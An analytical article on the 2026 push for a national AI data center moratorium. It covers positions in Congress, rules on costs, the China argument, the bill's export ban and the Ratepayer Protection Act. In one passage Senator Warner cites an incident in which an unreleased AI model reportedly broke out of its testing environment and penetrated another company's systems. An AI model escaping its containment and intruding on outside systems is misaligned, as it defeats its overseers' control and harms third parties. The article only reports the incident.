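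Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums in March, along with 12 states considering one. But a developer turned away by one county can try the next, which may offer a tax break. That helps explain why the backers want a national halt, which would stop developers from doing this. It would also override any town that wanted a data center. This seems at odds with the condition that communities should have the power to "approve or reject" data centers, since they could do neither during the halt.

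Of the three arguments, this one fits the bill's main provision best, because stopping construction directly prevents new demand, pollution and noise. But it does not explain the rest of the bill. Someone who cared only about electric bills and clean water would not need to make the end of the halt depend on approval of AI products, or to ban exports to Germany.

### The demand after the elections

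Sanders renewed his call for a moratorium on 5 November, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. He wrote in an article that they "must enact" one, citing lost jobs, children's mental health, privacy, electricity rates, water and the risk of losing control of AI. He added that voters in dozens of communities had just backed local moratoriums. On 7 November he posted the message "No more excuses. Democrats must deliver" with a list of policies and their poll numbers, including the moratorium.

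On *Meet the Press* the next day, Sanders named government health insurance for all and higher taxes on billionaires, not the moratorium, as his top two priorities for the new Congress, according to Portside's *‘No More Excuses,’ Thunders Bernie Sanders. ‘Democrats Must Deliver’* (2026). A post that day about the "BOLD change" that voters wanted did not mention data centers. In the 5 November article, he had explained how some of his health proposals could pass the Senate with 51 votes through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, but he offered no such route for the moratorium.

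At Food & Water Watch's press conference on 17 November, Jim McGovern appealed to Americans "from across the political spectrum" and accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI," as Times Republican reported. Chellie Pingree said data centers were straining the grid and polluting the air and water while energy prices were "already sky high in places like Maine."

Will Lawrence, a founder of the youth-led climate group Sunrise Movement, is probably a more useful recruit than Adam Hamawy, the other member-elect who joined the call. Most of the House bill's cosponsors hold safe seats, but Lawrence beat a Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, in a closely divided district that includes Lansing. He campaigned against new AI infrastructure, and *Lesson From Lansing* (Sledge, 2026) presents his campaign as a model for other swing districts. Democrats did well everywhere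 that year, so one win can't show that the issue decided the race, but it does show that a candidate could support a federal halt and still win there.

Lawrence also combines the local and global arguments, which few cosponsors do. In Democracy Now!'s *Will Lawrence, Sunrise Movement Co-Founder, Elected to Congress on Anti-Data Center Platform* (2026), he asked for a pause on advanced AI development alongside the moratorium. He described developers telling small towns that they would take the water and strain the grid, that success would put 10 or 20 million people out of work, and that "if it goes poorly, we may kill everybody by accident."

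Other campaigners were already focused on the 120th Congress. *Tell the Incoming Congress*, a petition from the media and internet policy group Free Press Action, asks the new members for a federal moratorium and "real guardrails to protect communities." It names no bill and doesn't mention AI products, shared wealth or exports, so a much shorter bill could meet its demands.

### Hawley's single condition

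Josh Hawley of Missouri, the only Republican senator to call for a national halt, wants something much closer to that shorter bill. *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) reported on 11 November that he had listed a moratorium among his priorities for his party's last six weeks in the majority. VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* reproduces the post, in which he also called for defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax, funding rural hospitals and passing an elections bill. Newsweek described the post as a reaction to Republican losses in both swing and strongly Republican states.

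Hawley's spokesperson said the halt should last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" with "guarantees of no rate increases." As in the Sanders bill, construction could resume only after a further act of Congress. Hawley's single condition corresponds to one of the eight in the Sanders bill, the requirement on consumers' utility bills.

Read literally, Hawley's wording is stricter than that requirement. Electricity rates also rise because of fuel prices, storms and aging lines, and Congress could hardly guarantee that they would never rise. He presumably means increases that data centers cause, and his earlier legislation supports this reading. The GRID Act, which he introduced in February with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make data centers bring their own power supply so that other customers did not pay for it, and would require them to disclose how much power they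 use. A similar law might end Hawley's halt, but the Sanders halt would continue because the law would meet only one of the eight conditions in the U.S. Senate text.

Hawley's concerns about AI go beyond his condition for ending a halt. In September he introduced a bill to deny large technology companies special tax breaks for data centers in low-income areas, which overlaps with the Sanders bill's ban on subsidies. He also opened an investigation of OpenAI after a July security incident involving its AI agents, and has asked at a Senate hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue." So he has chosen, at least for now, not to make AI safety part of that condition.

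A single condition would put more effective pressure on companies because they would know what they had to accept. Many already say they will pay for their own electricity, a commitment technology leaders made at the White House in March. But a halt on these terms could end quickly, leaving Sanders's demands on AI safety, jobs and shared wealth unmet and giving him no further leverage to win them.

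Few other Republican senators have taken a position close to Hawley's. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, because "people in Kansas are on fire." Newsweek listed Marshall among Hawley's possible allies, but supporting a county's right to refuse a project does not imply support for stopping construction in every state. Matt Hasan, an economist Newsweek interviewed, similarly distinguished a coalition "demanding accountability" from one ready to halt construction nationally.

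Neither Merino nor Newsweek reported that Hawley had introduced his own moratorium bill or joined S. 4214. As of 13 November, his proposal consisted of a post and a sentence from his spokesperson. Without bill text, nobody can tell which sites his halt would cover, whether it would stop projects already under construction, or who would decide whether a new law's guarantee was good enough.

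## The case for conditions before a halt

Most Democratic leaders want Congress to set terms for data centers and let companies that meet them keep building. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer of New York said at a Capitol Hill event with union leaders on 14 July that the caucus wanted data centers to pay their "fair share" and support healthy communities, but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports his remark and the views of other senior Democrats.

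Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader and also a New Yorker, was vaguer. On 30 June a reporter asked him about the national moratorium that Frank Pallone had endorsed six days earlier. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," Jeffries replied. He gave no argument against a halt, and "at this moment" left him room to support one later. Siegel and Portuondo took the answer as an attempt to keep his distance from an idea still "radioactive" among his colleagues.

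Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, openly disagreed with Pallone, though she said she understood his position. "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she said. She and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, were cosponsoring an alternative, the Ratepayer Protection Act, the House bill on who pays for data centers' power.

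### Why leaders prefer conditions

One reason to try conditions first is the economic cost of a halt. Suppose a utility needs $300 million of new lines and substations to serve a data center. If the law makes the developer pay for them, the developer will build only if the site is worth the extra cost, and other customers are spared that cost either way. A moratorium would stop the project even if the developer was willing to pay, and the area would lose the construction wages and local taxes. This argument is strongest for harms that money can cover. It is weaker for a noisy site next to a school, and it does not address Sanders's fear of AI that people cannot control.

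Schumer's audience had a direct interest in this because data centers and the power plants that serve them provide a lot of construction work. The Sanders bill would require union labor on future sites, but only after the halt ended, so it would first stop construction workers' current jobs. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, later backed a bill to speed up energy projects, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026).

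Conditions also seemed likely to keep Democrats united. Those who disagree about a moratorium mostly agree that data centers should cover their own costs. In July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act unanimously. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the moratorium's House sponsor, sits on the committee and did not vote against the bill.

The data center cost bill that the House passed was easier to agree on because it only required states to consider a standard under which data centers would pay for the infrastructure that serves them. Senate Democrats blocked it in September, arguing that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Democrats agreed on the direction but still had to settle how strict the rules should be.

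Finally, rules on costs can win Republican votes, while a moratorium had won almost none. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) described restrictions on giant data centers as a rare issue with huge support in both parties, although their critics saw no obvious next step after the House bill. A modest law would help a household facing a higher electric bill more than a strict bill that fails to pass. The risk is that members vote for the modest law, tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and never return to it.

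### Pallone changes the order

Pallone's position moved toward that of the leaders over the summer. When he endorsed a halt on 24 June, he said Congress should take the "political groundswell" against AI data centers seriously (Siegel 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). He favored a moratorium "until we can find a way to ensure they don't harm" the country's air, water and power bills (Washington Examiner, *Top House Democrat calls for moratorium on data centers*). Construction would stop until rules allowed it to resume, as in the Sanders bill, which has a longer list of conditions.

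By 29 July, Pallone had reversed the order and made a moratorium his fallback. He told Siegel that if Democrats won the House and he became chair of Energy and Commerce, he would first pursue "federal guardrails," meaning pollution rules, siting standards and protections for ratepayers. If Congress could not achieve that, he said, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real."

Pallone played down the difference, comparing his plan with that of New York, where the state had paused new permits while it considered its policies. "We're kind of both saying the same thing," he said. The two plans may have the same goal, but Pallone's would let developers keep building while Congress wrote the rules, and people living near the new sites would have to put up with the results in the meantime.

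Pallone said his call for a moratorium came from his central New Jersey district, where half a dozen towns had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected major projects. Castor said Pallone had told her that local governments there sent him resolutions against AI data centers "all the time." This local pressure helps explain why such a senior member took a position his leaders avoided.

It may also explain why his demands are narrower than Sanders's. His guardrails cover the problems that a town council usually hears about, such as electric bills, pollution and siting, but leave out the Sanders bill's broader demands about AI. Pallone also pointed to the guardrails that New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, had announced to control costs. Sherrill is a former House Democrat with a moderate record, so her example gave him a way to respond to angry towns without asking his colleagues to support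 a halt.

Meanwhile, Pallone's committee staff had spent about four months meeting with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about their projects' energy use, environmental effects and commitments to local communities. The meetings must have started around the end of March, well before he endorsed a moratorium, so first contact with the industry would not explain any later retreat from that position.

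The meetings were still going on in late July, and Pallone was using them to work out which guardrails to propose. That makes sense as preparation for detailed rules, because a committee needs to know how a company cools its servers to write a workable limit on water use, but not to ban construction.

The lack of enthusiasm in Pallone's own party probably mattered too. A committee chair who wants a vote of the full House normally needs the Speaker's help, and in a Democratic House the Speaker was likely to be Jeffries. Siegel noted that pushing a policy most of the party's members did not support could be a problem for a committee leader. Pallone dismissed questions about this, saying that everyone was concerned about data centers.

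### What a threat can achieve

Siegel called the moratorium a "cudgel" that Pallone would use to get strict regulation. A threat like this works only if companies believe it and can do something to avoid it. Pallone's version meets the second condition, because companies could drop their opposition to guardrails, or help write them, before any halt began. Under the Sanders bill, the halt would already be in effect, and only Congress could end it.

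It is harder to make companies believe the threat. As chair, Pallone could hold hearings on a moratorium and probably bring one to a committee vote, but he could not get it through the Senate or past President Donald Trump. Siegel judged that even aggressive regulation was unlikely to become law under divided government. A company planning its construction schedule would have little reason to expect a national halt before Trump's term ends in January 2029, especially since Pallone had just gone, within five weeks, from favoring a moratorium to holding it in reserve.

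A chair has more power over smaller matters. Pallone could refuse to take up bills that the companies want until those bills include guardrails. He could also call executives to testify about their electricity contracts and water use. He could do both even if no moratorium passes, and his public support for one suggests that he would be willing to.

A dispute in July over the Ratepayer Protection Act gives some evidence of how far members would go. The industry opposed late changes to the bill, according to Davidson (2026) in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. The dispute came within a month of Pallone's endorsement, so talk of a halt may have made members more willing to upset the companies, though pressure from voters could have had the same effect without him. Talk of a halt did not stop the companies from objecting to a bill far milder than a moratorium.

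### What the leaders did after the elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, which put Schumer in line to become Senate majority leader and Jeffries to become Speaker. They faced an early test on data centers the next month, in a vote on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The bill speeds up federal permits for fossil fuel and renewable energy projects and requires data centers to pay costs that their heavy demand creates.

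Moratorium campaigners were already fighting the bill. Food & Water Watch was among 185 organizations that had urged congressional leaders in October to oppose it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). Two days after the elections, Common Dreams' *'No Blank Checks for Big Tech'* (2026) reported plans for a protest outside Schumer's home to demand that he block what the protesters called a "dirty data center deal."

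Schumer was one of 14 Democrats who voted to advance the bill on 18 November, and he presented his support as a response to the high cost of living, according to Jones (2026) in a hostile commentary, *This Is Chuck Schumer’s Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data Center Bill*. His vote fits what he told the unions in July, since the bill helps companies build and makes data centers pay more of their own costs. Raphael Warnock, who had called for a statewide moratorium in Georgia, also supported advancing the bill in an earlier vote, according to the campaign site *No Dirty Data Center Deal*.

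Jeffries, by contrast, said on 30 November that "the overwhelming majority of House Democrats have real concerns with the legislation," and he urged members to vote against the rule that would open debate on it. Inquisitr reported his complaints that the bill went too far in weakening environmental laws, cut the time for filing lawsuits from five years to 150 days and could undermine tribal sovereignty. These are reasons to review projects more carefully, but they don't imply that the country should stop building data centers.

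The House voted 213 to 210 on 1 December to open debate on the permitting reform bill, with Jared Golden of Maine the only Democrat in favor. Congress finished work on the bill that day, giving the AI boom what Blum (2026) called "a major boost" in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. Trump signed it on 3 December, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*.

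These votes weaken the claim that conditions keep Democrats united. Schumer and Jeffries took opposite sides on a bill that allowed construction and set conditions on it, and fewer than a third of Senate Democrats voted to advance it on 18 November. But Democrats were arguing about how much environmental review to give up for faster permits. A bill that only made data centers pay their costs would probably divide them less.

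Pallone's main reported action after the elections was to try to amend the permitting bill. *Republicans Pass BAAJA Energy 'Reform' Bill* (Doktor Zoom, 2026), an article on the political commentary site Wonkette, reports that he, Jared Huffman of California and Rick Larsen of Washington offered amendments with Jeffries's support. This fits the approach Pallone had described in July. By 6 December there was no report that he had renewed his call for a moratorium, even though Democrats were preparing to take over his committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

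The moratorium was also missing from the leaders' best-known plans for the new Congress. ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) put health care and ending the war in Iran at the top of the House agenda. In early December, Beeton's *Elections Have Consequences* (2026) described Jeffries's plans for his first 100 days, including restoring food benefits and reversing cuts to Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes.

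Black Power War Room, a group of Jeffries's supporters, went through hours of interviews to collect every promise he had made for the 120th Congress. *The Jeffries Agenda* lists 20 commitments under six headings, none of which is data centers or AI. The cost-of-living promises cover groceries, gas, housing and the child tax credit but not electric bills. The list is not an official party program, but supporters trying to collect every promise would have had little reason to leave out a popular one.

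As of 6 December, neither Jeffries nor Schumer had publicly backed the Sanders bill. Times Republican called the people who urged its passage on 17 November "leading and incoming" House Democrats. The leading ones were Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree, who hold senior committee posts but do not set the party's position.

### The backers' reply

Supporters of a moratorium answer that guardrails written next year would come too late for towns where companies are already building data centers. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill in June, she asked Congress to stop the expansion of data centers "until we have a framework" for dealing with AI's harms.

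The new permitting law strengthens this argument. An analysis by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, quoted by Jones, found that BAAJA would make federal approvals "faster to obtain and harder to reverse." Symons (2026), in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap*, warned that developers would have two years under Trump to lock in their plans, and counted 35 applications already filed for data centers on public land. Senators Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley of Oregon proposed an amendment to prevent such projects, but the bill's four sponsors blocked it.

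The law's payment rules also have a gap. According to the Columbia analysis, large data centers would pay the extra costs of serving them, but the rules would not cover the higher wholesale prices that their demand causes. A data center could pay for its own power line and still push up the price that every utility in the region pays for electricity. These higher prices are a principal way that data centers raise household bills in PJM, the grid that serves New Jersey and all or part of a dozen other states, according to the analysis. Pallone's constituents could therefore see their bills rise even if every data center paid its "fair share" as the law defines it.

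Only some conditions come too late once a data center is running. Congress could still change what the center pays for electricity, limit its emissions or make it publish its water use. It could not easily move the building away from a neighborhood or give residents back a vote on whether it should be there. Lawmakers also tend to regulate existing sites lightly even when they could be stricter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict federal standards for new power plants but left many old ones under looser rules for decades. The backers are right that delay does lasting harm, especially on siting and local consent.

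But a halt would face the same delay. Trump can veto a moratorium as easily as strict guardrails, and a moratorium has fewer supporters in Congress. The reply shows that a halt would protect more communities if Congress could pass either measure tomorrow, but it gives less reason to think that demanding a halt would bring protection sooner.

The leaders' approach also has a timing problem. On the day of the House vote, Huffman argued that Democrats could get a better permitting deal in the new year by attaching it to a must-pass bill, and Doktor Zoom reported that Jeffries had made a similar argument in a private party meeting. Faster permits were the most obvious thing Democrats could have offered the industry in return for guardrails. Trump's signature gave companies those permits before Democrats took control, so Pallone will have less to trade for rules and a greater need for a credible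 threat.

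## The case against any halt

Some opponents reject even the threat of a halt. They include two Democratic senators, the Republican chair of House Energy and Commerce, the White House and the data center industry. Most argue that a halt would destroy jobs and help China overtake the United States in AI.

### Warner and Fetterman

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, rejected the idea of a moratorium at an Axios conference on 25 March, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. When an interviewer raised it as a way to ease the transition to AI, Warner replied, "That would be idiocy," according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). He said that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker" and that nobody could reverse AI's development.

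In *Why Democrats Will Shun the Sanders Ocasio-Cortez Data Center Bill*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute think tank, Steidler presented Warner's "idiocy" remark as an answer about the legislation. Axios reported that the question was about moratoriums in general, so the remark is little evidence of Warner's view of the bill's conditions.

Responding on X to a headline about the bill, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote that "a moratorium is China First" and that Congress could adopt "appropriate guardrails" without giving up the AI race, Fox News reported. In another post, he agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" to China.

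The Associated Press's first story, in the version Fortune published that afternoon as *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (Daly, 2026), quotes Fetterman's "surrender flag" post but does not mention Warner. Axios reported Warner's remark as an exclusive, and Latin Times later ran the two senators' statements together.

The China argument was already circulating among Democrats. In an opinion article, *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), Rep. Sam Liccardo of California rejected Sanders's call for a moratorium six weeks before there was a bill. He argued that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

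Warner still opposes a halt but has become more sympathetic to complaints about data centers. In June he said, "We're not going to stop artificial intelligence," and called for guardrails on both AI and data centers (Potomac Local News, *Warner Seeks Guardrails on Data Center Power Costs*, 2026). In July he introduced a package of AI bills while still rejecting moratoriums (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). By 24 September he was describing opposition to data centers in Virginia neighborhoods as part of a wider unease about AI that he shared (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026).

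Fetterman moved in the other direction, if he moved at all. In August, days after Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, restricted new projects, Fetterman rejected "political pandering and hyperbole over data centers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI 'doomsdaying' after Shapiro executive order*. On 31 August he endorsed President Trump's call to "Let Data Reign" and accused China of using misinformation to stir up opposition. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *John Fetterman backs Donald Trump on data centers* (2026) noted that he does not face reelection until 2028. Warner, by contrast, was on the ballot in 2026, in the state with the most data centers.

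### Guthrie and the White House

Brett Guthrie, the chair of House Energy and Commerce, wants to solve power shortages by increasing supply. On 12 May he criticized proposals to pause or limit data centers over their electricity use and asked Congress for faster permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. "We want to reform the process, not the standard," he said (Mackie 2026, *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform*). Faster permits would help in the long run, but a developer can often finish a data center sooner than a utility can build the plants and lines to serve it, and customers' bills can rise in the meantime.

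Guthrie held this view despite pressure at home. Davidson and Portuondo (2026), in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*, described his Kentucky district as one of the country's data center battlegrounds. In September, Guthrie told Politico that he was keen to pass bills to ease voters' concerns about energy and water. Davidson (2026), in *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*, reported that his committee held a hearing that week on making data centers pay for their water use and for upgrades to water systems.

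The elections did not change his mind. On 18 November, the day after House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to call for a national moratorium, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that he "remains firmly opposed." He will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take over the House.

The White House has been trying to speed up data center construction since before the bill existed. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on faster federal permits for data centers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the order in its proposals for federal action. The administration's March 2026 framework asked Congress to simplify permits so that data centers could generate power on site. It also urged Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for AI companies, according to Mollenkamp in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to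 AI impacts*.

The framework shares one of the bill's aims, keeping data centers from driving up electricity costs. But the White House first relied on a voluntary pledge. Daly reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon had agreed to build or buy new power for their data centers and pay for grid upgrades. Ocasio-Cortez said she wanted the pledge to succeed but households were not seeing lower bills. It was harsh to judge the pledge by household bills after only weeks, but her criticism was a fair warning about relying on a promise that nobody could enforce.

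Trump also argues that data centers make towns richer. Fortune's *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (2026) quoted him in August calling the jobs and taxes "enormous." On 31 August he wrote that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor." Two days later his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on CNBC that "data centers don't use water." That is false as a general claim, since many sites evaporate water to cool their machines.

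Not all Republicans who oppose a halt want to give data centers special help. A House bill from Michael Baumgartner of Washington would have kept permits for AI sites in force while opponents challenged the environmental reviews in court. Thomas Massie of Kentucky objected: "If the regulations are too onerous, repeal them for everyone." Republicans pulled the bill before its markup. Massie said others shared his discomfort, but a source familiar with the committee's thinking said the bill was pulled for procedural reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*.

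### Jobs, taxes and internet capacity

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposed the bill while its sponsors were still announcing it. Cy McNeill, who runs the group's federal lobbying, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would deprive the country of "hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs" and local governments of billions of dollars in taxes, and would restrict internet capacity. McNeill added that data centers supported 4.7 million American jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023.

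The 4.7 million figure counts jobs the industry "supports," not jobs at risk. Such counts normally include suppliers and the businesses where the industry's workers spend their pay. This one also covers data centers of every kind, and the bill would let existing sites keep running. The tax figure comes to about $34,000 per job, so it probably includes taxes from all those workers and businesses too. McNeill's much smaller figure for actual losses is more plausible because the bill would stop construction at once.

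A halt would affect construction workers first. *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a site in Abilene, Texas, with more than 5,000 construction workers. Electricians there earn about $35 an hour, nearly double what local homebuilders can pay. A halt would take away that gain. The higher wages also suggest that the site is drawing workers away from housing, so not every job there is a new one for the town.

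Another opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future*, cites figures from Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, showing that contractors' backlog of work had fallen to its lowest level since early 2024, with the steepest declines at small firms. Workers who lost data center jobs in such a market would have trouble finding other projects.

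The association cannot speak for construction unions, because most of its members are nonunion firms and it has long opposed project labor agreements, which the bill would require on future sites. Neither article quotes a building trades union on the bill, and neither does Steidler, who also stresses the boom in work for plumbers, electricians and pipe fitters. The best evidence of the unions' position is the AFL-CIO's support for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The AFL-CIO includes most of the building trades unions, so its support suggests that they want construction to continue, but it is not a formal position on the Sanders bill.

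Steidler calls data centers a large and predictable source of money for schools and lower property taxes. A halt would postpone payments from new sites but leave those from existing sites in place. How much revenue a town would miss depends on the tax breaks it has given, since most states offer data centers tax incentives. Curi reported that Virginia lawmakers were considering repealing a long-running exemption.

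The warning about internet capacity has some basis, because the bill's power test would cover large sites that do no AI work. A halt would not switch off any service, but if demand kept growing, ordinary websites and AI companies would have to compete for the same computers, and prices would probably rise.

### Separate remedies

Many opponents accept that data centers and AI cause problems but consider a halt the wrong remedy. The Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, argues that electricity demand will keep growing, so the country will need more power with or without AI. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) is less hostile to pauses and accepts that a local moratorium can give a community time to negotiate if officials use it to collect data and consult residents. For the longer term, it recommends public reporting and enforceable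 protection for ratepayers. The Sanders bill also includes reporting but does not set up any consultation during the halt.

Separate remedies might look like Warner's July package. The table compares the package with the Sanders bill's conditions, using details from Belmore (2026), *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*.

| Sanders bill's condition | Warner's nearest proposal |
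|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | Mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release |
| Prevention of job displacement | A fund for retraining, tuition and moving workers to new roles |
| Shared wealth from AI companies | No direct equivalent, though limits on a data center tax break would help pay for the fund |
| No increase in consumers' bills | The same aim, in standards for data centers |
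| No harm to climate or environment | Clean power, limits on water use and public reporting |
| Local power to approve or reject | Disclosure of secret agreements before a local government grants benefits, and setbacks from homes |
| No government subsidies | A federal tax break only for efficient and sustainable sites |
| Union jobs | No equivalent |

Bonus depreciation is a tax break that lets a company deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over many years. Limiting it to data centers that meet set standards would reward those projects without stopping the rest. A company in a hurry could give up the tax break and build anyway, so this condition is a weaker tool than a legal requirement.

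A separate law would address safety better than a halt to construction. Warner cited an incident in which, he said, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and penetrated the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A halt would not have prevented this, because it happened on computers that already existed, but mandatory testing under secure conditions might have.

The narrower bills had also stalled. On 24 September Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass another testing bill, written with Brian Schatz of Hawaii, by unanimous consent. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he said. Opponents of a halt can show that each problem has a more precise remedy, but backers can answer that Congress has not enacted those remedies either.

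### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

A halt in the United States would stop American computing power from growing while China's continued to grow, although it would not make China build faster. It could also push investment and skilled people abroad.

Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* says that China's generating capacity reached 3.96 billion kilowatts in March 2026, up 15.5 percent in a year. That increase of roughly 530 gigawatts is almost nine times the 60 gigawatts of data center capacity forecast in the article for China in 2030. The comparison overstates the power available, because solar and wind farms produce only part of the time, but the margin is very large. Chips are a tighter limit. American rules restrict what China can buy, and its own factories make fewer and less capable AI chips than American companies can get.

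The effect of a halt therefore depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the United States had five times as much AI computing power as China and stopped adding more. China would catch up in about four years if its computing power grew by half each year, or in a little over two if it doubled each year. A pause of a few months would barely change the gap. The Sanders bill has no end date, and Congress could easily take years to agree on its conditions, so the China argument is much stronger against this bill than against a short pause.

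The argument is even weaker against pauses in single states, because developers can build in other states in the meantime. Fetterman nonetheless called New York's one-year pause on permits a win for China.

Fetterman also claims that China is stirring up the opposition. Chinese state media have criticized American data centers, according to the same opinion article. Brookings argues that such claims overlook the public's real concern about electricity rates, water and the environment. The complaints could be true even if Chinese propaganda spread them, and members of Congress would still have to judge whether data centers were raising their constituents' bills.

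### What the export ban could do about China

The bill's export ban is its response to the China argument. For example, a Chinese company might want to fill a new AI data center in Inner Mongolia.

The company could try to buy chips from an American supplier such as Nvidia, but the export ban would stop this because China has no laws comparable to the bill's conditions. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but administrations have changed the limits several times. Under the Senate text, the Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" these exports, so an administration could no longer relax the limits as part of a trade deal. The ban would also cover less advanced chips.

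A buyer could instead get American chips through a dealer in Malaysia, but the ban covers reexports and would usually stop the chips from reaching Malaysia's AI data centers in the first place. Smugglers evade the existing controls, and the bill does not fund the additional inspectors that a wider ban would need.

Renting chips is a larger gap, because section 4 covers only hardware. The company could train its model over the internet on chips in an existing data center in Singapore, or even in the United States, and no hardware would cross a border.

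Finally, the company could buy chips that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made. The chips would never leave China, so American officials could not stop a shipment. The United States already claims authority over some foreign chips made with American technology, but the bill does not expressly address them. The ban could still slow production by cutting off imported parts, such as the fast memory chips that AI processors need, from suppliers subject to American export law.

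The ban would do less to restrict the machines that make chips. These machines meet the bill's definition of hardware because they contain integrated circuits, but the ban applies only to hardware for use in an AI data center or for training or running AI models at scale, and factories use the machines to make chips. The bill would leave in place other American rules that restrict sales of these machines to China. It therefore adds little to the restrictions on the equipment for which a country trying to make its own chips depends most on foreign suppliers.

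The ban works better against American companies that might move their projects to Canada or the Persian Gulf, because they could not take American hardware with them unless the host country had comparable laws. That largely answers the warning that a halt would just shift construction to friendly countries, but it would badly hurt American chip companies. They could not supply new AI data centers at home or, in most cases, existing or new ones abroad. Foreign customers would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei once it could make enough chips. An opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram argues that better chips lead to better applications, more investment and more developers on American platforms. The ban would interrupt that cycle and might help a Chinese competitor start its own.

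At the March press conference Sanders gave a different answer to the China question. He said that "in a sane world" American and Chinese leaders would meet and agree to avoid a technology that could destroy humanity. An agreement that limited both countries would answer the objection far better than an export ban, but the bill does not tell the president to seek such an agreement. Negotiators could offer to extend the halt or threaten to end it, though only Congress could carry out the threat.

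## Whether cost rules can pass without a halt

Backers of a moratorium doubt that Congress will set serious rules for data centers while companies are free to keep building them. Events in 2026 partly support this view. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on who pays for data centers' power, passed the House almost unanimously in September and then failed in the Senate. But nine weeks later, a rule on the same subject became law as part of a bill that also speeds up permits for energy projects.

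### What the Ratepayer Protection Act would do

Republican Gabe Evans and Democrat Kathy Castor introduced H.R. 9340 on 18 June, six days before Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House moratorium bill. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). State commissions set most household electricity rates, and PURPA requires them to consider a list of federal standards, which they may reject.

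The bill would add a standard for customers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026), a utility's rates or contracts for such a customer would have to recover the full incremental cost of serving it. This is the cost of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment the utility would not otherwise have needed.

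The customer would also have to provide financial assurances. Suppose a utility spends $90 million on a line and a substation for one data center and plans to recover the money over 15 years, at $6 million a year before interest. If the data center closes after five years, the utility still has $60 million to recover. It would probably recover that money through other customers' bills unless the developer had provided a deposit or guarantee to cover it.

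But a state could comply fully without adopting any of this. Its commission would have to start considering the standard within a year of the bill's enactment and finish within two. Under PURPA the commission must hold a public hearing and give written reasons if it refuses, so consumer advocates could at least present evidence.

The bill's wording is weak for a legal reason. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld PURPA's requirement that states consider federal standards. But Congress cannot give orders to state officials, so a bill that told state commissions to adopt the standard would probably lose in court. The Constitution still did not limit Congress to an optional bill, because Congress can act through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

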